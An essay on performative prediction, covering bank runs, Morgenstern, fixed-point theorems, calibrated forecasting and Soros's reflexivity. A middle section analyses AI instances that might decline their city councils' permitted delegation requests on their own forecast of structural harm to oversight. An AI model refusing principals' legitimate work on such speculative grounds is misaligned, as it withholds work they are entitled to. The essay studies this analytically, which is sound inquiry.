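# Performative Prediction and Reflexivity When AI Systems Act on Forecasts of Social Effects

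## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative forecast affects the outcome it predicts. Forecasts of bank runs are often performative. If enough depositors read and believe that a bank will run out of cash next week, they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can empty a bank that would otherwise have stayed open. Forecasts of eclipses are not performative, because announcing one does not change when the moon covers the sun. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about whether anyone can correctly forecast events that the forecast itself influences, and computer scientists have worked on the same problem since 2020 under the name performative prediction.

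A forecast can change what it forecasts if someone who learns of it can affect the outcome and would act differently as a result. Eclipse forecasts don't meet this condition, because nobody can move the moon. Several early writers drew the line between nature and society, but that doesn't quite work, because forecasts of some natural events can also affect their outcomes. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) lists climate forecasts with market and election forecasts, because governments base policy on them and the policy affects later weather.

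A forecast's effect also depends on who learns of it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no causal power, from public ones, which can alter events, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). If an analyst writes "this bank will fail by Friday" in a notebook and shows nobody, we can grade the forecast as we would an eclipse forecast. If a newspaper prints the same words on its front page, they could help cause the bank to fail, making a forecast true that would have been false if kept private.

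### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts. The classic account is a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In 1932, the fictional Last National Bank is solvent, and a large part of its assets is liquid. One Wednesday, a rumour that it is insolvent brings a crowd of depositors to the counters. The queue alarms other depositors, who join it, and by the end of the next day the bank is insolvent. Its loans and reserves had not changed before the run, but its stability depended on depositors' confidence, which they lost.

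In Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and prompts new behaviour that makes it true. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the person who spread the rumour about the bank can cite its closure as proof of having been right all along. Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White union members kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and short of work after the First World War, thousands of Black workers did take jobs from employers facing strikes, which seemed to confirm the charge. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton pointed to industries where unions had since admitted Black workers and Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared. The fact that a forecast came true does not show whether it would have come true if nobody had stated it.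 Merton's evidence is the right sort because it compares what happens while people act on the belief with what happens once they stop.

Later writers have both narrowed and broadened the term. The sociologist Michael Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds the condition that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief produced the result, as panicking depositors fail to see that they caused the bank to close. Philosophers of science usually define the term more broadly. *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) requires only that spreading the prediction be causally relevant to bringing the event about. The broad sense fits forecasts by AI systems better, because a forecast can influence an event even if the AI understands that influence and the event had a fair chance of happening anyway.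 The investor George Soros built a theory of financial markets on this kind of two-way causation, which he called reflexivity.

The opposite case is the self-defeating forecast, which helps prevent the outcome it predicts. Merton discussed it in a 1936 article on unintended consequences, then mentioned it only in a footnote in 1948, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". Econlib's *Unintended Consequences* illustrates it with warnings that population growth would end in mass starvation. The warnings helped spur the farm research that made it unlikely.

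Twenty years before Merton's parable, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasts normally defeat themselves. His 1928 book *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting") attacked the forecasting services of the day, including the Harvard Economic Service, which predicted the business cycle from three curves. Morgenstern objected that economic samples were small and mixed, and that the underlying processes were too irregular to yield more than loose laws. Better data could not answer his other objection, that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). If everyone expects prices to rise in the autumn, buyers stock up in the summer, and the autumn rise does not happen as forecast.

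Morgenstern used an example from Sherlock Holmes, in which Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty by train and can ride to Dover or get off at a station on the way. If Moriarty expects Dover, Holmes should get off early. If Moriarty foresees that, Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning continues without end. Any forecast of Holmes's stop that both men know gives one of them a reason to make it false. Morgenstern thought that adding more people makes the problem worse.

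Only the first of the argument's two steps is secure. A forecast that people believe does change what they do, but the change does not necessarily make the forecast wrong. In the case of the Last National Bank, the reaction made it right. A forecaster can also take the reaction into account. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that under a fairly mild condition some forecast exists that still comes true after publication. Even a sympathetic historian, Leonard (2010), finds in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory* that Morgenstern approached economic prediction from several angles and contradicted himself. The contrast Leonard reports still holds, which is that an economist's forecast can change economic events while an astronomer's cannot move the stars.

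### Three routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast can change an outcome only if someone or something acts on it, and the effect depends a good deal on who or what that is.

A forecast can change what it forecasts, first, through people who believe it and act on it. Merton's depositors did this, and so do drivers who hear that a road is clear, switch to it and fill it up. Prediction markets are a current example. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price serves as a public probability. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) traces how this price can affect the event. When the price of a contract on a candidate's victory rises, for example, onlookers take the rise as a sign of what informed people think. Donors then move their money, journalists reframe their coverage and politicians revise their plans, all of which can alter the candidate's real chances. A high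 price can also reduce a favourite's chances, if the favourite's supporters decide that they need not bother to vote or the trailing side mobilises. To tell whether a forecast will be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, one therefore has to know how its readers respond.

In the second route, an authority acts on the forecast, whether or not the public has heard of it. On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London released a report on the Covid-19 epidemic. A chart in the report showed that projected demand for critical-care beds would far exceed the number available, even with the mitigation measures then under discussion. The UK government's scientific advisers discussed the work that day and called for immediate school closures two days later. The government dropped its earlier strategy and within days adopted almost everything the Imperial team had recommended. Van Basshuysen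 and colleagues regard this influence on advice and policy as well documented. They are less sure how much the model directly changed private behaviour, though people in many places cut their contacts before any rule required it.

The report's worst curves were projections of what would happen if the government took no further measures. The government did take further measures, so the lower death count neither confirmed nor refuted those projections, although critics later compared the two and called the model too pessimistic. A prediction, by contrast, is a statement about what will actually happen, and only a prediction can be self-defeating in the strict sense.

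On the third route the forecaster itself acts on the forecast, as video platforms already do. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a recommendation model that predicts that a visitor will like a video. The platform therefore displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Nobody has to read or believe the prediction. Even a private forecast that never leaves the machine can change the outcome if the machine's behaviour depends on it. The Imperial team could treat the government's decision as somebody else's, but a forecaster on the third route has to predict an outcome that depends on what it will itself do after making the prediction.

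When an AI system working for people or institutions uses a forecast to decide whether to do a task, its decision can change the forecasted outcome. Some of the forecasts it might use are about the effects of AI itself.

### Why an AI might act on a forecast of structural harm

The best-known forecast of this kind is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and thought. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and willing compliance has reasons to keep them educated and reasonably content. Those reasons weaken as AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute for people in one role after another. Humans can lose influence without any AI plotting it, because firms and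 governments that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that delegate to AI. Losses in one area spread to others, as when companies made rich by automation use their money to shape policy. Eventually, the paper predicts, humans permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It also argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

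The harm in this thesis is structural, meaning damage to how a society works that no single task causes. An AI could do every task honestly and well, for people with good reasons to want it done, and the damage would still add up. The thesis also includes guesses about how people will respond to the prospect it describes. One of its mechanisms is self-fulfilling: firms and workers who expect AI to take over a skill stop investing in it, which makes the takeover more likely. When Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, they answer "not necessarily", which amounts to a guess that the warning will not prevent what it predicts. They base that guess on an argument about incentives, without measurements of how people respond.

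Developers' guidance gives an AI some reasons to act on such a forecast rather than simply do the work. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but will not break the safety codes that protect others. It treats harm to society as a reason against doing a task, and gives more weight to harms that are widespread or hard to reverse. It also says that Claude's decisions are "more like policies than individual choices" because so many people send it similar requests, and suggests that Claude imagine a thousand users sending the same message before it settles on a response.

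Anthropic designed that exercise for a somewhat different problem, in which a few malicious users are hidden among many harmless ones. It has to be adapted for structural harm, where no user is malicious and the harm comes from what they all do together. Anthropic also gives Claude reasons not to refuse. It tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and it lists people's autonomy and legitimate authority among the values to weigh. Claude may also do what someone asks while saying honestly that it has concerns. So an AI that foresees structural harm can decline the task or flag the harm and carry on, and in both cases its forecast has begun to affect the world.

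### The hundred councils

In a hypothetical region, each of 100 city councils has its own instance of an AI model, meaning a separate running copy. The council is that instance's principal, the organisation it works for. Eighty of the councils want their instance to take over the review of the city budget from human staff. This may be an excellent idea for any one city, because the review would be quicker, cheaper and perhaps more accurate. But oversight of budgets across the region depends on enough cities keeping people who can read the accounts and challenge them, and it fails if more than 60 councils delegate the review.

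Each of the 80 instances forecasts that oversight will fail, because 80 is more than 60. If the forecast is recorded but not acted on, it is correct.

If the instances act on the forecast, the result depends on how the councils respond. If all 80 instances decline and the councils accept this, nobody delegates, oversight survives, and the forecast turns out false because the instances acted on it. If they decline but 65 of the councils buy the same service from another supplier, oversight fails as forecast and the refusals have achieved very little. If the instances instead flag the danger and leave the choice to their principals, oversight holds only if at least 20 councils decide not to delegate, which brings the total down to 60 or fewer. The warning could also make things worse, because the 20 councils that had meant to keep their human reviewers might hear that regional oversight will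 fail anyway and stop paying for them.

This case also resembles the Holmes and Moriarty problem, because each instance's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. An instance that expects the others to decline can conclude that the danger has passed and that it may as well help its own council as asked. A single council's choice changes the result only if exactly 60 others delegate. If all 80 instances reason this way, they all help, and oversight fails.

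In all of these versions, oversight fails if more than 60 councils delegate, because the example stipulates it. But the instances started from an unconditional prediction that oversight will fail, and that prediction may no longer be correct once they and the councils they work for have acted on it.

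## When a published forecast can still come true

An AI instance that knew how the hundred councils react to forecasts could allow for their reaction and publish a probability of failure that will be right once they have all responded to it. Grunberg and Modigliani asked when such a forecast exists for market prices, and Simon asked the same about elections. Simon worried that a published poll can move votes towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect), so a pollster could measure voters' intentions perfectly and still get the election wrong by publishing the result.

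### The fixed-point theorem

Let p be the published forecast, and let the response function R give the outcome R(p) after people respond to it. The forecast comes true if R(p) = p, in which case p is called a fixed point of R. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that at least one fixed point exists if the outcome stays within known bounds and R is continuous, which means that its graph has no jumps.

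For a single number between 0 and 1, such as a probability or a share of the vote, the proof is short. It uses the gap R(p) − p between the outcome and the published forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0, the gap is positive or zero because the outcome cannot be below 0. If the forecaster publishes 1, the gap is negative or zero because the outcome cannot be above 1. Because R has no jumps, neither does the gap, so by the intermediate value theorem there is some p from 0 to 1 where the gap is zero and the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

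Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same argument as a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square, the outcome runs up the side, and the two are equal on the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal if the pencil is never lifted and stays inside the square. When the forecast consists of several numbers, such as the prices of many goods, the result follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to more dimensions.

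A forecast that gives a probability comes true if the event has that probability after publication. A single outcome can't confirm this, because an event with a probability of 0.53 either happens or doesn't.

### Republishing until the forecast is right

Suppose an analyst publishes the probability p that budget oversight in the councils' region will fail, and a higher p leads more councils to keep their human reviewers. After publication, the probability of failure is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. A forecast of 0 leaves it at 0.8, and a forecast of 1 lowers it to 0.3.

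An analyst who publishes 0.8 will be wrong, because the warning cuts the probability to 0.4. If the analyst corrects the forecast to 0.4, the councils relax and the probability rises to 0.6. Further corrections give 0.5, 0.55 and 0.525. They converge to the fixed point, which is the solution of p = 0.8 − 0.5p, or 0.8/1.5 (about 0.533). Each correction lands on the other side of the fixed point and half as far away, because the slope of R is −0.5. A forecast published at the fixed point is correct, and it still makes failure a good deal less likely than 0.8.

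This method fails when the response is steeper, even though a fixed point still exists. Let R(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1 so that it remains a probability. The fixed point is 0.5. An analyst who starts at 0.52 moves to 0.47, then to 0.545, 0.4325 and 0.601, and each error is 1.5 times as large as the last. Within a few more rounds, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 indefinitely. With a slope of exactly −1, the errors stay the same size and the forecast alternates between the same two numbers.

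A correct forecast can still exist in the steep case. A forecaster who knows R can solve R(p) = p and publish the answer once, without revising it as the public reacts. The philosopher Roger Buck had read the 1954 theorem roughly as a claim that forecasters can catch up with the public if their successive corrections converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that Buck had misunderstood the theorem, which concerns whether a correct forecast exists.

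Knowing R is difficult, though. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is making a correct private forecast, since publication adds no obstacle in principle. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that the forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast. In the councils' case, suppose the analyst publishes 0.533, assuming that every council will believe it, but only half do. If that halves the effect, the response is 0.8 − 0.25p, and the true probability after publication is 0.667. The correct forecast would have been 0.64.

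This problem is less serious in some settings of Palacio-Vera's own model. The model includes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. It also includes "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Both revise their expectations after each mistake. With enough hermits, the system settles at an equilibrium that doesn't depend on how many people believed the forecast, so anyone who can make a correct private forecast can make a correct public one. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the forecaster's credibility becomes the main obstacle to a correct public forecast.

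A fixed point can also be hard to compute. When the forecast is a single number, a forecaster who knows a continuous R can find a fixed point by repeatedly halving the range. If the outcome at 0.5 is above 0.5, for example, a fixed point lies in the upper half. This method doesn't work when the forecast has many numbers. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that for predictive models with many parameters, once the response even slightly amplifies changes in the model, finding a fixed point is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists doubt that any fast general method exists for finding a Nash equilibrium. The result holds even when the response is linear.

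### Responses with a threshold

Continuity fails when someone acts only if the forecast passes a cutoff. Suppose all 80 AI instances help their councils if the published probability of failure is at most 0.5 and decline if it is higher. What the councils then do is somewhat uncertain, so let the probability of failure be 0.8 if the instances help and 0.1 if they decline.

No forecast comes true here. Every forecast of 0.5 or less produces 0.8, and every forecast above 0.5 produces 0.1. An analyst who keeps correcting the forecast alternates between 0.8 and 0.1 indefinitely. The most accurate forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.3.

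Such cutoffs are common. Doctors treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a set level, and schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a stylised Covid-19 case in which officials impose distancing if the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing prevents those infections. No single forecast is right in this case, though a separate forecast for each policy would be.

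The cosmologist John D. Barrow made a more sweeping objection in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. He argued that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things like choices, and that Simon's argument about elections was therefore invalid. Strictly speaking, this is correct, because votes come in whole numbers and so a vote share moves in steps. But if the outcome never jumps by more than some amount, the proof above still yields a forecast that is wrong by no more than that amount. In an electorate of a million whose members change their minds at slightly different forecasts, each step is a millionth of the vote, which is too small to matter to a pollster. The councils' case is different because 80 instances of the same model switch at the same forecast, and the probability jumps by 0.7.

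Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled markets under uncertainty and found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### Several forecasts that would all come true

The 1954 theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after publication is

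f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so these are the fixed points. The same bank with the same loans has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run, depending on which of these forecasts the newspaper prints, and each would be accurate.

If a forecast is slightly off a fixed point, replacing it with the probability it produces multiplies the error by roughly the slope of f at that point. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1 and 0.64 at 0.9, so small errors there shrink. At 0.6 it is 1.225, so they grow. If the newspaper prints 0.5, the probability of a run becomes 0.476. If it prints that next, the probability becomes 0.446, and the forecast continues down towards 0.1. If the newspaper starts at 0.7, the forecast rises to 0.718, then 0.738, and eventually approaches 0.9. The middle fixed point is therefore a tipping point, and a forecaster who keeps correcting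 the forecast this way ends up at 0.1 from anywhere below 0.6 and at 0.9 from anywhere above it.

The forecaster has even more freedom than the three fixed points suggest, because p and f(p) never differ by more than about 0.08. If the newspaper printed 0.3, the probability of a run would be 0.246, and most readers would consider 0.3 a good forecast. Almost any number the newspaper prints will turn out to be roughly right, so the newspaper can in effect choose how likely the run is.

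Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as a standard of honesty, because a forecast far from the outcome it causes is useless as a guide to action. They also say that fixed points are not all one might care about, and that a forecaster should choose good ones over bad ones. Depositors would prefer the fixed point at 0.1. But choosing it means deciding what should happen to the bank, and a reward for accuracy may give the forecaster an incentive to prefer one fixed point over another, or to report something that is not a fixed point.

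This ambiguity disappears when the forecast influences the outcome weakly enough. If any change in the forecast changes the outcome by at most k times as much, for some constant k below one, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point. Repeated correction then converges to it from any starting point, as it did with 0.8 − 0.5p.

### Calibrated forecasts without continuity

When no single number comes true, a forecaster who makes many forecasts can still be right on average by randomising. In the councils' threshold case, the analyst could make forecasts for many similar regions, each of which responds to its own forecast. The analyst publishes 0.50 in four of every seven regions, chosen at random, and 0.51 in the rest. Oversight fails in 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, so the overall failure rate is 50%, close to the average forecast of 0.504.

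Perdomo proved in 2025 that a forecaster can always pass a collection of tests efficiently, even when the forecasts affect the outcomes. The forecaster sees a stream of cases, such as patients with known ages and smoking histories, and each patient's outcome may depend on the forecast in any way, including with sudden jumps. Each test assigns a weight to every combination of case and forecast, and the forecaster passes if the weighted average of the errors is close to zero. A test that weights every case equally checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome. Other tests check the same thing among smokers, for example, or among cases where the forecast was near 0.3. A forecaster that passes them all is calibrated within each of those groups as well as overall.

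The method goes through the cases one at a time and keeps a record of past errors. For each candidate forecast p, the forecaster adds up the errors in earlier cases, giving more weight to those where both the case and the forecast were similar to the current case and p. A positive sum means that forecasts like this one have been too low, and a negative sum means they have been too high. The forecaster publishes a p at which the sum is zero. If there is none, the forecaster publishes 1 if the sum is positive at p = 1, or 0 if it is negative at p = 0. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025), a survey of this family of methods, describes this kind of forecasting as correcting past mistakes without trying to foresee anything.

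This gets around the threshold problem because the forecaster chooses the weights. If the weights vary continuously with p, so does the sum, and the intermediate value theorem guarantees a suitable p. The 1954 argument needed people's responses to be continuous, whereas this one needs only the weights to be. After n cases the forecaster has n slightly different rules and picks one at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many cases halve it, which is about as fast as anyone could learn if the forecasts had no influence.

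Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, have since proved a related result for forecasters who randomise among whole models. It greatly reduces the number of different models a forecaster must try out on the public, again without assuming anything about how people respond.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the method above is built to pass tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly equally. In the example with seven regions, anyone who sorts the forecasts by their exact value will see that failure follows 0.50 in 80% of cases and 0.51 in only 10%. But the analyst can move the two forecasts closer together, say to 0.50 and 0.5001, and then those tests will not detect the difference.

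Perdomo also shows that calibrated forecasts can be close to useless. Suppose that the probability of an event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who randomises equally between 0.5 and a number just above it can come arbitrarily close to passing every continuous test. But the forecast is always about 0.5 and the event happens about half the time, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Their average squared error is about 0.25, which is about as high as any forecast could produce in this example. A forecaster who always published 0 would be slightly miscalibrated, because the event would still happen 1% of the time. But the average squared error would be only 0.01, because publishing 0 makes the event rare and therefore easy to predict.

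Calibration may also be the wrong goal when the forecast event is a harm. In the threshold case, oversight fails in half of the regions when the analyst's forecasts are calibrated. If the analyst published 0.6 for every region instead, every forecast would be wrong, but oversight would fail in only a tenth of the regions.

### What remains of Morgenstern's argument

If the response to a forecast varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published. Over many cases, a forecaster can be calibrated whatever the response. Morgenstern's general claim that widely accepted forecasts defeat themselves is therefore false.

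His example of Holmes and Moriarty holds up better. Let p be the published probability that Holmes rides to Dover. If p is above one half, Moriarty goes to Dover and Holmes gets off at an earlier station. Otherwise Moriarty waits at that station and Holmes rides on. This threshold response has no fixed point. It has the same form as an example from Farina and Perdomo, in which a forecaster who always predicts the latest outcome alternates forever between 0 and 1. If the forecaster instead predicts the average of all past outcomes, the forecast settles near one half. That forecast is calibrated over many journeys, but Moriarty can't use it to decide where to wait today.

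The modern result also needs many cases with a stable pattern of response, which Morgenstern thought economic data lacked. An analyst with records from hundreds of similar regions could learn from past forecast errors how councils respond. The instances in the hundred councils have only one region, whose oversight either fails or survives, and no record of 80 copies of the same model acting on such a forecast before. They would have to estimate the response function before publishing anything. If that function has a jump, even a perfect estimate might leave them with no single probability that is true once published.

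## Self-fulfilling forecasts and Soros's reflexivity

Merton's bank run takes two days and ends with the forecast fully true, but a financial boom can go on for years. Investors' optimism improves the figures that seem to justify it, the better figures make investors more optimistic, and eventually both collapse. The hedge fund manager George Soros built a theory around this pattern in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987). Most economists ignored the book, but the theory received more serious attention after the 2008 financial crisis, and *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) restated it for an academic journal.

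### Causation in both directions

Soros begins with fallibility, the idea that people can know individual facts but their overall view of any situation they take part in will be biased, inconsistent or both. People act on these faulty views and so change the situation.

Soros argues that thinking has a cognitive function, by which people try to understand the world, and a manipulative function, by which they try to change it to suit themselves. Causation runs from the world to the mind in the first and from the mind to the world in the second. His 1994 talk *The Theory of Reflexivity* uses the milder name "participating function" for the second. Reflexivity arises when people do both at once. For example, investors try to find out what a company is worth, but the price they pay for its shares can change its worth.

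Soros contrasts the statements "It is raining" and "I love you". The first is true if it is raining, whatever anyone believes. Saying the second can change how the listener feels, and the listener's reply can change how the speaker feels, so making the statement may make it more or less true.

Soros calls feedback between beliefs and facts negative when it brings the two closer together and positive when it drives them apart. His booms involve positive feedback. As in Merton's bank run, people's belief changes the facts in the direction they expect. But the depositors' belief ends up matching the facts exactly, whereas in a boom the facts change too little and the gap widens until people notice it.

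Soros also came to think that reflexivity matters only some of the time. In the 1994 talk he said his 1987 book had overstated reflexivity by presenting it as the general case. In many everyday situations, he said, beliefs and facts tend to converge, and ordinary scientific methods work well enough.

### How a boom can raise its own earnings

Soros's original case was the late-1960s boom in American conglomerates, companies that grew by buying other companies. Investors judged them by earnings per share, the yearly profit divided by the number of shares. The investors' own expectations could raise this number.

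A conglomerate earns $100 million a year and has 100 million shares, so it earns $1 per share. Investors expect fast growth and pay $30 per share, or 30 times earnings. Another company earns $50 million a year, but investors think it dull and value it at only 10 times earnings, or $500 million. The conglomerate buys this company by issuing 16.7 million new shares at $30. It now earns $150 million on 116.7 million shares, which is about $1.29 per share. Earnings per share have grown by 29%, though neither business has improved. If investors still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $38.57, and the conglomerate can use its shares to buy another company in the same way.

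If investors had expected no growth, they would have paid 10 times earnings for the conglomerate too. It would then have had to issue 50 million shares to buy the same company, and earnings would have stayed at $1 per share. So forecasts of no growth and of 29% growth each come true if investors believe them, which means the response function has at least two fixed points.

The high one can't last, though, because the conglomerate has to buy a company half its own size every time to repeat the 29% rise. The targets must earn $50 million, then $75 million, then $112.5 million, and by the tenth purchase about $1.9 billion. A 2008 essay in The New York Review of Books describes how this limit became apparent. Saul Steinberg's group bid for Chemical Bank, the banking establishment fought it off, and investors began to question the conglomerates' reported growth. In *Financial Markets*, a lecture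 given forty years after the bid, Soros (2009) also treats its failure as the turning point, though he remembers the target as Manufacturers Hanover.

Soros drew a sequence of eight stages from this case, which Skidelsky (2001), in *The World on a String*, calls an archetype of boom and bust. At first, a company's earnings improve and few people notice. Then investors recognise the trend, and their expectations reinforce it. A setback tests their confidence. If the trend survives, later setbacks no longer shake their conviction, and the gap between expectations and reality widens until it is too large to ignore. In the twilight period that follows, people keep buying although they no longer believe in the trend. When the trend turns, prices crash, then recover a little because the pessimism was also excessive.

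According to Soros, every such boom combines a real trend with a misconception about it. Investors in conglomerates treated the growth in earnings per share as independent of the price they paid for the shares. Banks that lend against property make a similar mistake when they treat the value of a building as independent of how easily people can borrow. Easy credit raises property prices, so fewer borrowers default, lending looks safer, and banks relax their standards further. The bust is faster than the boom because borrowers who can't repay have to sell at the same time, which pushes prices down.

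Something similar could happen to the hundred councils. Suppose a few councils hand budget review to AI because they think human reviewers are disappearing. Experienced reviewers leave the profession, students stop training for it, and the remaining human reviews get worse. Other councils take the decline as evidence that the first ones were right. Their misconception would be that the quality of human review doesn't depend on how many councils pay for it. A property boom ends in a crash that exposes the mistake, but the councils might have nobody left who could spot theirs.

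### Can anyone test the theory, and is it new?

Soros studied under the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must make predictions that observation could refute. Soros's own theory does badly by this standard. In the 2009 lecture, he says that only the order of the stages is predictable, not their length or strength, and that negative feedback or a government can cut the sequence short at any point. Few, if any, price charts seem inconsistent with this. He had expected the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 to end what he saw as a decades-long "super-bubble" in credit. When it didn't, he classed the crisis as a test that the bubble had passed.

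Soros concedes that his account is pseudo-scientific by Popper's standards, and adds that the rival theory of efficient markets is too. That theory holds that prices already reflect all available information and that any deviations are random. In his defence, he says he tested his ideas by betting on them. When his expectations differed from the market's, he took a position, and when he lost money, he re-examined his reasoning.

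Cross, Hutchinson and colleagues (2013), in *Reflections on Soros*, point out a weakness in using trading results to test reflexivity. A prediction tests several assumptions together, so its failure doesn't show which of them was wrong. In 2008, for example, Soros was by his own account right about the direction of markets but lost money because he underestimated how violently they would swing. His positions were too large, and he had to cut them at bad moments. Such losses don't necessarily show whether reflexivity is right, and neither do profits. Skidelsky doubts that Soros worked out a system in advance, and thinks that he acted on instinct and theorised about it as he prospered.

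Parts of Soros's theory are easier to check than the whole. Anyone with a conglomerate's accounts can calculate how much of its growth in earnings per share came from issuing expensive shares. This is enough to show that market prices sometimes change the fundamentals they are supposed to reflect, the claim Soros thought his critics kept missing.

Economists have also objected that reflexivity is not a new idea. Robert Solow, writing in *The New Republic*, doubted that Soros understood simultaneous equations, in which two quantities each depend on the other. *Reflexivity and equilibria* (Guala, 2013) argues that standard theory can describe feedback loops with models that have several equilibria, or with cascades in which people copy one another. It adds that people and theorists sometimes lack the information to locate the equilibria and the tipping points between them.

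Economists usually assume rational expectations in such models, meaning that people's forecasts are right on average given how everyone acts on them. Forecasts that meet this condition are a fixed point, and the example of the made-up conglomerate has two. So Guala is right that standard theory allows two-way causation.

But the assumption also removes fallibility, which Soros thought came first. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, support him, arguing that existing models leave out uncertainty in which nobody knows the probabilities. A model with two equilibria gives the forecasts that would come true, but it doesn't show that investors will ever settle on one of them.

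*Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* (Hommes, 2013) describes laboratory markets in which people forecast a price that itself depended on their forecasts. The rational-expectations price was 60. With negative feedback, where high forecasts lowered the price, the market reached 60 after about ten rounds. With positive feedback, Hommes reports, people agreed on a price of around 30 within two or three rounds, and their forecasts were almost self-fulfilling.

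Forecasters can be far from the equilibrium and hardly notice. Suppose the price is 60 plus 0.95 times the gap between the average forecast and 60. If everyone forecasts 30, the price is 31.5. Each forecaster is off by only 1.5 and has little reason to suspect that 60 is the only forecast that would be exactly right if everyone made it. If they all revise to the latest price each round, they need about 14 rounds to close half the distance to 60. In this example, standard theory correctly identifies the only fixed point, but Soros is also right that forecasts can stay away from it for a long time.

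### An option formula that changed option prices

Social scientists have also studied a self-fulfilling belief that was a mathematical formula. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, up to or on a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who wrote about the Last National Bank, derived it in a different way. In theory, a trader can copy an option's payoff by borrowing money and continually adjusting a holding of the share, so the option should cost the same as the copy. That cost depends on the share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price fluctuates), which is the only input that has to be estimated.

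The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in the same year. Options had long had a bad reputation as a form of gambling, and several American states had once banned them. In their history of the exchange, *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) credit economists with helping to make options trading respectable. They argue that the formula's close fit with the exchange's prices developed over time, rather than reflecting a pattern that was already there. Markets changed in ways that made the formula's assumptions more accurate, and traders used it for arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive.

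Suppose the formula gives $5 for an option trading at $6. In arbitrage, a trader would sell the option for $6, spend $5 on copying it, and keep the difference. As more traders do this, their selling pushes the price down towards $5. If the option trades at $4, their buying pushes it up. The formula assumes that adjusting the copy costs nothing, so it also became easier to act on as trading became cheaper.

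Not every formula would have worked. In the example, the trader profits only if the copy actually costs about $5, and traders who relied on a badly wrong formula would have lost money and dropped it. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, notes that MacKenzie calls it a "crude claim" that authoritative people could have made an arbitrary formula work. Healy also warns against defining performance too loosely, since people make option prices and so trivially "perform" any theory they trade on. The interesting claim is that using this formula made prices fit it better than they otherwise would have. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, defends that claim but adds that using the formula never made it wholly or permanently true.

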